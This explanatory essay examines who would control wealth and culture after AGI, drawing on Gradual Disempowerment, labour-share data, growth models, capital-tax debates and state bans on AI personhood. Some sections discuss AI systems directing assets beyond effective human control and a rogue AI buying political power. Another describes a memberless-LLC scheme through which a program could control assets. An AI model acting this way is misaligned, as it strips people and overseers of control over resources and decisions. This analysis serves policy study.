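# Who would shape culture and goals if AI systems held most of the wealth

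## What would it mean for AI systems to hold most of the wealth?

Most people live on what they earn by working. If machines could do nearly all paid work, that income would go instead to whoever owns or controls the machines. That could be a large part of the population, a small group of investors and executives, or conceivably the AI systems themselves. Economists and AI researchers have begun to study how each outcome could happen. Much of their writing is about living standards, but some is about culture, meaning the stories, news, entertainment, religion and ideas about how to live that people make and pass on. Money pays for much of culture, and culture affects what people buy, whom they vote for and what they think is worth pursuing.

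Much of the discussion of culture starts from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. No society has yet gone through anything like this, so the literature consists mainly of models, historical comparisons and arguments, with a few measurements from present-day economies.

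Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI able to do essentially all the work that people do for pay. Authors differ on whether this includes physical work. In a chapter on growth and labour after AGI, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) defines it as computing power being able to perform all economically valuable work, which on its face includes physical work such as plumbing. Full automation is the state of an economy in which machines can replace human labour in every task that growth depends on. In Restrepo's model, some people may still have jobs doing "supplementary" work, which growth does not need, but labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

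Forecasts from 2026 for the arrival of AGI run from the early 2030s to the middle of the century, partly because definitions differ. In July 2026, Metaculus, a public forecasting site, listed October 2032 for the first general AI system, under criteria that include a physical assembly task. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked about a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. People with strong forecasting records gave 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. All these dates are for what AI can do, and a shift in who holds wealth would presumably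 take longer.

### Income, capital and purchasing power

Income is money received over a period, such as a month's wages or a year's rent. Wealth is what someone owns at a given moment, minus debts. Capital is the part of wealth that helps to produce income. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that capital includes physical things such as factories and data centres, as well as money. For example, a data centre that runs AI systems for paying customers is capital because it helps to produce income.

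National accounts divide income between workers and owners. The labour share is the fraction that workers receive in wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes as profits, dividends, rents and interest. If the labour share is 60%, workers get $60 of every $100 of income and owners get $40, though many people are both workers and owners. If machines did all the work, owners would get the whole $100, and the distribution of income would depend on who the owners are.

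Purchasing power is the share of total spending that a person or group can direct. It depends on wealth and income but is not the same as either. An heir who reinvests every dividend may spend less on films and music than a nurse with no savings, although he could outspend her at any time. The culture that gets made now depends on actual spending, but people with money in reserve could change what gets made later.

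AI systems fit badly into this scheme. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit points out that economics has relied on a clear line between things and people. A tractor, for example, raises a farmer's productivity but makes few decisions and learns no new tasks. An advanced AI system could multiply like capital but act and learn like a worker. Law and politics, not the technology, would then determine whether its earnings count as a return to its owner or as its own wages. Kulveit leaves open whether people would own such systems as they own other capital, whether that ownership would be closer to slavery, or whether the systems would own themselves.

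### Owning an asset and deciding how it is used

A person with a pension owns a claim on hundreds of companies and typically chooses none of them. A fund manager picks the shares and votes at the annual meetings. The saver still benefits and can usually move the money elsewhere, so most people wouldn't say that the manager holds the saver's wealth. People tend to treat legal title to an asset, the benefit from its proceeds and control over how it is used as one thing, but the example shows that they can be separate.

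Legal ownership is also weaker than it looks. Kulveit observes that a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or a company runs. It has force because a state is willing and able to enforce it. Most economic models assume this enforcement, and so they also assume a good deal about government.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives historical examples. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but it mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that emerged. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act. The aristocrats kept their land as it became a smaller part of a larger economy, whereas the kings lost the decision-making power that had come with their titles. The royal case is an imperfect precedent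 for a quiet loss of control, because Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France lost their powers to armed opponents, and later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind.

People who let AI systems handle their money could also end up owning it while the systems decide how it is used. Delegated spending is the buying and investing that an AI system does with a person's or firm's funds. Like hiring a fund manager, it doesn't by itself transfer wealth to whoever makes the decisions. It begins to matter when the owner can no longer find out what the system is doing, stop it, or take the money back.

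### Three ways the ownership could fall out

Under broad human ownership, most people draw an income from the machines. They might hold shares directly, hold them through a pension or public fund, or receive payments that the state funds by taxing capital. Tom Davidson, who writes on AI and the concentration of power, argues that even if AI systems earned substantial wages of their own, people could tax that income at more than 50% and distribute the proceeds. He makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes on the paper. A household that owns shares relies on the state to protect its property, while one that lives on transfers relies on the state to keep paying after it no longer needs the household's work.

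Davidson expects that, if nobody intervenes, a small fraction of people will go on owning capital after wages disappear, AI systems will invest it for them, and economic power will become much more concentrated. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by considering incentives, arguing that once machines replace labour, society has less reason to care about people in general, and existing powers become more effective and harder to dislodge. Most people could then lose nearly all their influence even if humanity as a whole formally kept all of its influence.

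AI-held wealth comes in a legal and a practical form. In the legal form, AI systems own assets in their own name, which would take a change in the law, since software today is property and property does not own things. In the practical form, people or companies remain the owners on paper while AI systems direct the assets without effective human control. Davidson names a route to each. AI systems could gain property rights and save their wages, or imperfectly aligned systems could make more and more production and consumption decisions for people while failing to represent their interests. (An AI system is "aligned" to the extent that it does what its developers or users want.)

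He doubts that competition alone would push anyone towards the legal form, since an owner can compete just as hard by letting AI systems earn money for him with no oversight. That is a fair point about legal title, but a weaker one against the practical form. An owner who exercises no oversight can rely only on the system's alignment, so the argument depends on how good that alignment is.

There is no sharp boundary between the scenarios. In a company with ten shareholders, AI systems might run everything from product design to investment. If the shareholders can replace the systems and redirect the profits, this is ownership by a few. If they sign whatever is put in front of them because they cannot understand it, the wealth is AI-held in practice, although public records would look the same in both cases. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though technical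 alignment has been solved are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He does not derive this estimate from a model.

### Why wealth bears on culture

Films, newspapers, churches, schools and games all need money, whether from tickets, subscriptions, advertising or gifts. Funders rarely dictate the content, but work that nobody will fund tends to stay small. Audiences also contribute their attention, which publishers and platforms sell to advertisers. That attention is worth more when the audience has money to spend. If people lost most of their purchasing power, both their spending and their attention would have less influence on what gets made.

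Culture also affects who holds wealth. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, while cultural change alters how people behave as buyers and voters. A society that came to think it natural for AI systems to own property would be more likely to let them do so, while one that thought it absurd would tax or forbid it. An account that treats wealth only as a cause of cultural change, and not also as a result of it, is therefore incomplete.

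### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps. They first assume that the economy, culture and the state now serve human preferences fairly well. They claim only that what these systems produce fits what people want to some degree and that AI could reduce this fit, not that present institutions are just. Second, they attribute the fit to two kinds of human influence. People steer the systems explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human workers and human minds.

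The implicit part is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A company has to offer terms that employees will accept. A government that depends on its citizens' work, and on the taxes from it, has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whether or not it cares about them. Ideas have so far needed human writers, teachers and performers to spread them. All these people have influence even if they don't intend to, because the work stops if they refuse to do it.

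In the third step, AI takes over the work, and both sources weaken together. The implicit one disappears because the systems no longer need people. The explicit one weakens because much of it depended on that same need: most consumers spend money they earned as workers, and voters depend on a state that has had practical reasons to heed them. In the fourth step, AI systems may pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. A media company that profits from compulsive viewing, for instance, could get better at producing it. In the fifth, problems spread between domains, as when wealth buys favourable laws and those laws produce more wealth. In the sixth, the failures add up until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, and the loss becomes effectively irreversible.

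A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. "Position" means that the paper defends a view. The mechanisms it describes are individually familiar, but the argument depends mainly on the claim that they would combine and go uncorrected. Nobody has been able to test that claim.

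Two figures for the United States indicate how much influence is at stake. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and the labour share at about 60%. Other sources support the spending figure. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024), from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 67.8% for the first quarter of 2024, and AP's *Consumer spending pushes US economy up 4.4% in third quarter* still used 70% in January 2026. But the share has varied widely. FRED's annual table of the same series (2025) shows 81.8% in 1932, in the depth of the Depression, and below 54% in 1942, when the government had turned much of the economy over to war production. Consumers can lose a large part of their weight in the economy within a decade if another buyer takes over more of the spending.

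The labour share in nonfarm businesses was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). These businesses produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. The series omits government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing, so it cannot show that the 60% figure is wrong. It does show a decline. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that the share was 63.9% on the same measure in early 2000. The decline began long before AI systems could do much paid work, so the record low is poor evidence of what AI has done so far. Workers in these businesses still receive more than half of what they produce, which is a long way from full automation.

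Neither statistic measures influence directly. Consumer spending could stay at 70% of GDP with the labour share near zero if owners spent their profits or the state distributed them. Kulveit argues in his later essay that if AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending should count as consumption too. Total consumption would then be a poor measure of how much of the economy was serving people.

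Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep a good living, perhaps a better one than today, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct all spending at first, and then total income grows a hundredfold while human income only doubles. People are then twice as rich but direct only 2% of spending. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs such as food and shelter. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment through prices, because land and energy go to the highest bidder, and a group with 2% of the purchasing power may be outbid for necessities. Growth could prevent this by making land and energy cheap, or a state could reserve some of both for people. Much then depends on whether people still have enough influence over the state to get that protection.

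Davidson replies that people who still have much more money than AI systems will dominate demand for culture, which will probably keep AI-made culture serving human interests. Kulveit holds that culture shapes much of what people want, so AI systems able to change those wants could redirect human money without owning it.

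## Who receives the income when machines do the work?

Davidson's reply relies on people keeping most of the money. Several billion households could hold it, or a few thousand very rich ones, and the two groups would probably pay for different films, schools and political causes. Who gets the money depends on how much income goes to capital and who owns that capital.

### Hammers and robots

Suppose a workshop has ten carpenters with a hammer each. Ten more hammers would add little, since nobody would be free to use them. Adding capital that needs workers to operate it makes each hammer less valuable and each carpenter more valuable. But if the owner adds robots that swing their own hammers, the hundredth robot can be nearly as useful as the first, and the owner has no reason to pay a carpenter more than a robot costs for the same work.

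Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly firms shift towards capital when labour becomes relatively expensive. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) gives the example that if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour, the elasticity is 2. Adding capital raises capital's share of income when the elasticity is above 1, and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1, because the return on each unit then falls faster than the number of units rises.

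A production function with a constant elasticity, σ, turns this into numbers. Let k be capital per worker as a multiple of today's level, so that k = 1 now, and let a be the weight on capital, which equals its share of income today. Output per worker, also as a multiple of today's level, is

y = (a·kᵖ + 1 − a)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output. Multiplying that return by the amount of capital and dividing by output gives

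capital share = a·kᵖ / (a·kᵖ + 1 − a)

Take a = 1/3 and let capital per worker grow 100-fold. If σ is 2, then p is 1/2 and kᵖ is 10, so the capital share is 3.33/(3.33 + 0.67), or about 83%. If σ is 0.5, then p is −1 and kᵖ is 0.01, and the share falls to about 0.5%. The same function also gives wages and the total income of capital owners, again as multiples of today's level:

| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wages | Owners' total income |
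|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 83% | 16 | 4 | 40 |

Wages rise in every row. With an elasticity of 2, they quadruple, even though workers' share of income falls from 67% to 17%. With an elasticity of 0.5, owners have 100 times as much capital, but their total income from it falls by 98%. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare such owners to people who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new well gains, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and everyone else benefits.

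In a December 2025 essay, Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, and Dwarkesh Patel, an interview podcast host, respond to the economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. So when the rich accumulated capital, they pushed up wages and held down their own returns. Trammell and Patel argue that accumulating capital will no longer have these effects once AI and robots can replace labour, and that inequality will then tend to grow as Piketty described.

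It is hard to tell from the statistics whether the change has begun. Trammell and Patel write that the capital share in developed countries has historically been between 20% and 40%, and that it has recently risen to as much as 44% in American nonfarm businesses, though the share for the whole economy is lower and flatter. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, cites a paper by Atkinson that finds no fall in the labour share when the accounting rules are held constant. Trammell prefers a measure that counts the labour in the whole supply chain, including the labour that made the machines. By that measure, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics has been very stable at about half. If machines were already replacing labour throughout the supply chain, it would probably show in this industry.

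### Restrepo's model

The constant-elasticity formula is weak here because it treats the elasticity as a fixed number, whereas AI would change which tasks machines can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the tasks themselves. His two main assumptions are that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power ("compute") can do what a person does, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, so that workers and compute each earn what they add to output.

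Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become infinitely valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which he says includes literature, arts and crafts, and hospitality. Much of what people call culture would therefore be supplementary in his sense, however much they valued it.

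Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work. If, for example, only people produced energy and machines did everything else, the output of everything else would keep growing, energy would become scarcer by comparison, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute to produce energy too. People may keep some supplementary work because they do it cheaply enough that the compute is worth more elsewhere.

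After that, people and machines no longer multiply each other's output. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is simply

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The labour share is H/(Q + H). Since H stays roughly constant and Q keeps growing, the share goes to zero. Adding supplementary work can only make it smaller.

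Restrepo cites rough estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, about 10²¹ for all the world's computers today, and possibly 10⁵⁴ for the long-run limit of computing. Eight billion brains at the top estimate would total about 10²⁸, so machine computing power would have to grow roughly ten million times before labour's share of income fell to half. At the long-run limit, that share would be too small to measure. A brain's computing power is a crude stand-in for the computing power needed to replicate someone's job, so the calculation is better evidence that labour's share would fall than of how soon.

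The same logic sets a ceiling on wages. If the compute that replaces a nurse rents for $80,000 a year, no hospital will pay her much more than that, and her pay will stay there even if the economy grows a hundredfold. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also had to compete with data centres for land and energy, its members could end up poorer. The result also applies only to workers as a group, so one worker's pay can still drop suddenly when software becomes able to do the last task that only she could do.

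### Why Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing

Restrepo's model includes owners of compute but does not determine who they are. Trammell and Patel start from who owns capital now. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

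But people do not all hold the same mix of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and the poorer half hold roughly half of their wealth in housing, which plays no part in making chips or robots. The richest 1% own 54% of the public shares held by American households, while the bottom half own 1%. Because shares would gain most from automation, Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could reach about 0.95 even if everybody saved and invested in the same way from then on.

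Differences in saving and returns would push it higher. Suppose a family has wealth W, earns a return r on it, receives other income w such as wages, and saves a fraction s of everything. Its wealth grows each year by s × (rW + w). Dividing by W gives the growth rate:

growth of wealth = s·r + s·w/W

The second term, growth from saved wages, lets people without capital catch up. A household with $100,000 in wealth and $60,000 in wages that saves a tenth of its income adds 6% to its wealth each year from wages. For a family with $100 million, the same wages and saving rate add less than 0.01%. If wages disappear, or stay fixed while fortunes grow, this term shrinks toward zero and wealth grows at the saving rate times the return.

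Two hypothetical families, the Adlers and the Bakers, each start with $1 million and no wages. The Adlers earn 10% a year on their wealth and save 80% of that income, so their wealth grows at 8% a year. The Bakers earn 6% and save 50%, so theirs grows at 3%. After 50 years the Adlers have about $47 million and the Bakers $4.4 million. After a century the Adlers have $2.2 billion and the Bakers $19 million, and the Bakers' share of the combined wealth has fallen from half to under 1%. The Bakers are much richer than when they started, but they have suffered what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The difference in returns accounts for much of the gap. If the Bakers also earned 10%, the Adlers would be about 17 times as rich as them after a century, instead of 114 times.

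Trammell and Patel think the rich would earn higher returns even once everybody can ask an excellent AI adviser, because some of the fastest-growing companies take money only from large private investors. They report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, which they explain by saying that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess. Trammell sounds less worried in a later interview with Patel. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public before long, and guesses that over time it will become easier for ordinary people to own a slice of everything. If he is right, differences in saving would matter more than differences in returns.

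Inheritance would then largely determine who receives the income. Today, young people can build up capital by saving from their wages, whatever their parents had. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. Large fortunes have often ended with an heir who spent everything. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to guard against this with trusts that limit what heirs can spend, since a family that lost its capital would have almost no way to earn it back.

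They expect similar trouble between countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive, but this strategy no longer helps much if labour is not needed. Oil and minerals would not make up for the loss soon, since natural resources account for only about 5% of world income.

### How far the capital share could rise

Albrecht accepts that AI could make it easier to substitute capital for labour, and that this would raise capital's share of income. But he argues that the share need not rise all the way to 100%. If labour keeps any value, owners would have to accumulate capital forever for the share to reach that point, and people only pay for new machines if the return covers depreciation (the value that machines lose each year) and compensates them for waiting.

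The production function above supports his view. With an elasticity of 2, the return on a unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below a third of its starting level. Suppose the return starts at 15% a year before depreciation and investors need 9%. They stop adding capital when capital per worker reaches about six times today's level, and the capital share settles at 56%. Capital would accumulate forever only if the starting return were above 27%.

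Albrecht thinks the required return could be much higher than 9% for AI, because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, machines must earn more than 33% a year, no matter how many there are. Trammell and Patel cite the same 30% figure for AI chips, though for a different purpose.

One reasonable reply is that robots that build robots would make capital cheaper to replace and remove some of the shortages that lower returns. Albrecht agrees that both effects make endless accumulation more likely, but doubts they would be strong enough at every level of capital. Restrepo's model cannot settle this because he assumes that compute grows without limit and doesn't ask whether investors would want to pay for it. His result that the labour share goes to zero follows from that assumption.

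A capital share of 70% or 80% would still give most income to owners, so much of Trammell and Patel's conclusion holds even if Albrecht is right. But people would still earn some wages, and the wage term in the growth rule is what allows poorer families to catch up. Inequality would probably be very high but not grow forever.

### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive global tax on capital, which they call "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, because about half of bequeathed wealth is money people had meant to spend if they lived longer, so taxing it would do less to discourage saving. The tax has to be global because fast growth makes capital very mobile. An investor with equal holdings in two countries can send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, the lower-tax country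 would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade, while at 100% it would take a year.

Albrecht replies that savers can avoid the tax without moving capital abroad, by spending their money instead of investing it. Less investment leaves workers with less equipment, and their wages fall. An international agreement can stop capital from leaving a country but cannot make anyone create it. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today.

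Albrecht's point is strongest while wages are still a large part of income. Suppose workers receive only 5% of all income. Even if a 10% tax on the owners' income cut wages in half, workers would lose 2.5% of total income, and the tax would raise several times that amount. During a transition in which workers still receive half of all income, the same tax could easily do them more harm than good.

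In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added a passage on another option, a flat consumption tax whose revenue the state pays out equally to everyone. The tax would not discourage saving, but it would let ownership of capital become more concentrated. Someone who cares only about living standards might accept that, but Trammell and Patel also care about political power, so they prefer to spread the capital itself.

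All of these taxes require a state willing to collect them. Trammell and Patel argue that people could keep influence over the state after their work loses its value, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, and AI may spread that ability widely. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this in a comment under their essay. He points out that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A population able to threaten its rulers this way would also give them a reason to want a smaller population. I found no reply in the exchange that shows how threats could be a dependable basis for democracy.

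Threats against the machines' owners are a poor basis for a tax system, because the owners would have a strong reason to disarm the people making them.

### Work that people want from other people

Imas thinks some human work could stay scarce and well paid because customers want a person to do it. He calls this the relational sector, and it includes more than dancers and musicians. For example, software might handle all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis while patients still pay extra to hear the result from a person.

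In the interview with Patel, Imas describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered far more for a human-made print than for an AI-made one. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. Imas infers that buyers value a connection with a particular artist. This preference helps live performance and original art more than films and recorded songs, which mostly reach people as one of millions of copies.

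Restrepo anticipates part of this argument. He suggests that an AI therapist with enough compute, which is available at any hour and knows the patient perfectly, could make up for the missing human touch. If no amount of compute can replicate some services, his first assumption fails and the wages of people who provide them have no ceiling.

The labour share would then depend on what people do with their extra money. If they soon tire of what machines make, they will spend more and more of it on human services. Trammell's central prediction is that this won't happen, although he says it could go either way. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago who predicts that people with plenty of horses, yogurt and yurts will spend the rest of their wealth on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible part of spending.

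Trammell also argues that someone who always wants more capital, perhaps to settle other star systems, will save more than someone content with good food and live music. By the growth rule, the first person ends up with most of the wealth and spends it on machines. Imas answers that rich people have usually wanted admiration, and have paid for libraries and much else to get it. He accepts that Trammell's argument works for anyone who wants to accumulate wealth for its own sake. A few such people might be enough for most wealth to be spent on machines, if they and their trusts lasted long enough.

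### Would people be stuck in their ranks?

L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024) is mainly about social mobility. Rich people now find it hard to turn money into results because talented people are rare, difficult to judge and often committed to their own projects. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. But anyone who can pay for the chips can copy an AI that does the work of a researcher or engineer. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without having to find founders.

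L Rudolf L expects AI to narrow nearly all the routes by which outsiders have risen, including business, science, ideas and politics. Politics might narrow least, since voters may insist on human politicians. Those who held capital when AI replaced labour would keep a permanent advantage. He worries about this even if everybody lives well, because outsiders have caused much of the world's change, and people who already have money and power rarely want to change much.

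The growth rule supports only part of this. If every family saved the same fraction and earned the same return, all fortunes would grow at the same rate and their ranking would never change. But families differ, so patient owners would move up the ranking, as would those who take enough risk to grow without going bankrupt. A family with no capital and no other income would stay at zero whatever the growth rate.

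Even a modest public payment could change that. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives an extreme example in which everyone receives $50,000 a year and capital grows a thousandfold annually for a while. A person who invested half the payment would have $25 million a year later. The important division might then be between generations, because people who had been investing for centuries would be far richer than anyone born later.

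Alexander gives other reasons why ranks might not stay fixed. Large families could split up fortunes, though he doesn't expect this to matter much, and the arithmetic supports this. Four children per generation of 30 years divide a fortune at about 4.7% a year, so one that grows 8% a year still grows about 3% a year for each heir. He puts more hope in governments, arguing that voters may tolerate very rich people while growth depends on private investment but lose patience with immortal ones who do no work.

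L Rudolf L expects no such levelling. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. That record is a good reason to doubt that voters would equalise wealth, but it is weaker evidence against a basic income, which a very rich society could fund with a small tax. A basic income would let people live comfortably, and thrifty people could save some capital, but the largest fortunes would remain almost intact.

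Some of those fortunes would go towards changing what other people think. Trammell mentions political, philosophical and religious influence as reasons to keep accumulating after every personal want is satisfied. Rivals for such influence can always use more money, because the amount each needs depends on what the others spend.

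## Could wealth held by AI systems outgrow human wealth?

Trammell and Patel worry about inequality between people who own the machines and people who own very little. AI systems could become rivals to both groups, but only if they had wealth of their own to invest. They might own it legally, or control it in practice because nobody could effectively overrule them.

### What the law allows

An AI system cannot own anything in the United States today. Only a legal person can hold property, sign a contract or go to court, and the law treats AI as an object. But companies are legal persons too, so a legislature, or possibly a court, could give software a similar status. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four states that have passed laws against this. Idaho was the first, in 2022. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States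 Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), and Utah's followed in 2024. FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker, dates Tennessee's law to 28 April 2026. That law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the state's definition of a "person".

AI was a minor part of the early laws. Idaho's bill, which predates ChatGPT, also covered animals and environmental entities, and the public debate was mostly about those. Utah's law also denies personhood to land, plants and bodies of water, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban*. More recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin focus on AI and would stop it from owning property or holding corporate office. The sponsors of Tennessee's bill were reacting to robot chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots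 on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state to pass one. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) shows that the state's House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March, but lists no action after it reached the Senate's agenda in April. The bill probably stalled, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the state had adopted very little AI regulation.

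The bans change little for now, because AI systems had no property rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising such rights later. None of them has an expiry date, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), though a later legislature could repeal them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026. The European Parliament considered the opposite course in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to look into an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, mainly to settle who pays for damage. The Commission never proposed one.

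The bans also leave room for workarounds. AI Frontiers points out that they do not address whether AI systems can run a company, which is a legal person. Such a company would normally still have human owners, but the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that it could have none. Someone could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The program would then direct the company and its assets without owning them. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for about 90 days, so the scheme would need a state with looser rules, or perhaps two companies that own each other.

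A trust is a weaker tool because its legal owner is a trustee, who must be a person or an institution, and an AI system could not go to court if the trustee ignored its instructions. A cryptocurrency wallet needs no legal person, since anyone or anything with the secret key can spend its contents. But software has no legal remedy if someone steals the coins, and whoever operates the computer it runs on can usually copy the key.

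The best-known AI system with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, connected to the social network X in June 2024. According to press accounts, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, the chatbot promoted it, and people sent some of the coins to the chatbot's wallet. In November the market value of all the coins passed $1 billion. The wallet held well under 1% of them, but that was enough for headlines about the first AI millionaire. The price later fell by more than half. Ayrey controlled the wallet, so the chatbot did not hold this wealth legally or in practice. But the case shows that an AI system can attract money without doing paid work if people find it interesting.

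### Should AI systems have property rights?

The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could own property and make contracts. One reason they give, according to AI Frontiers, is that a court could then punish an AI system by taking away the money or computing power it needs to pursue its goals. The system would not have to be conscious to respond to this, just as companies respond to fines without being conscious.

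They also use game theory. Suppose that people and a capable AI system have different goals, and that each side can attack the other or leave it alone. In an illustration with made-up payoffs, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other side gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Property and contract rights would let the two sides trade, which might raise the payoff from peace to 6 each, so a side that attacked a peaceful partner would end up worse off. Each side would still want to attack if it expected an attack, so trade would make peace possible but not certain.

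The argument that trade would keep the peace depends on people having something to trade. After full automation, their labour would be worth little to an AI system, and they could mainly offer land, chips and legal permission. If the AI system could get these by force using fewer resources than trade would take, the gains from trade might be too small to prevent conflict. Fines deter an AI system only if it has savings to lose, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires AI systems to accumulate some wealth, which is what worries its opponents.

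Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and ethics of AI, argues that if an AI system has the kind of mind that entitles a person to freedom, running on chips is no reason to deny it freedom. He compares AI systems to children, whose parents let them gain adult freedoms and become powerful. Few people would think it right to design a child to serve someone else. Barnett accepts that granting AI systems this freedom could lead to what he calls peaceful disempowerment, in which people lose most of their share of wealth and influence but continue to live well. He thinks violence is more likely if AI systems have no legal way to pursue their goals. He also favours moving slowly, because people have long experience of how children turn out but none with advanced AI.

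Barnett leans towards the view that an entity matters morally if it has meaningful preferences, whether or not it feels anything. Many people would want to know whether AI systems are conscious before giving them property, and experts disagree on whether they are. In a survey cited by The Regulatory Review, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Even a conscious AI system would not obviously have a claim to unlimited wealth, because a society could protect it from cruelty without letting it buy farmland.

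*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* also describes the case against such rights. A rogue AI system could use them to buy companies and build political power, though a sufficiently capable one might do this without legal status. A company could create many digital persons to multiply its influence. It might also try to blame accidents on software that has no money to pay for them. AI Frontiers therefore suggests narrower bans, for instance on AI systems holding bank accounts or trading shares, and warns that general bans could lock in a mistake.

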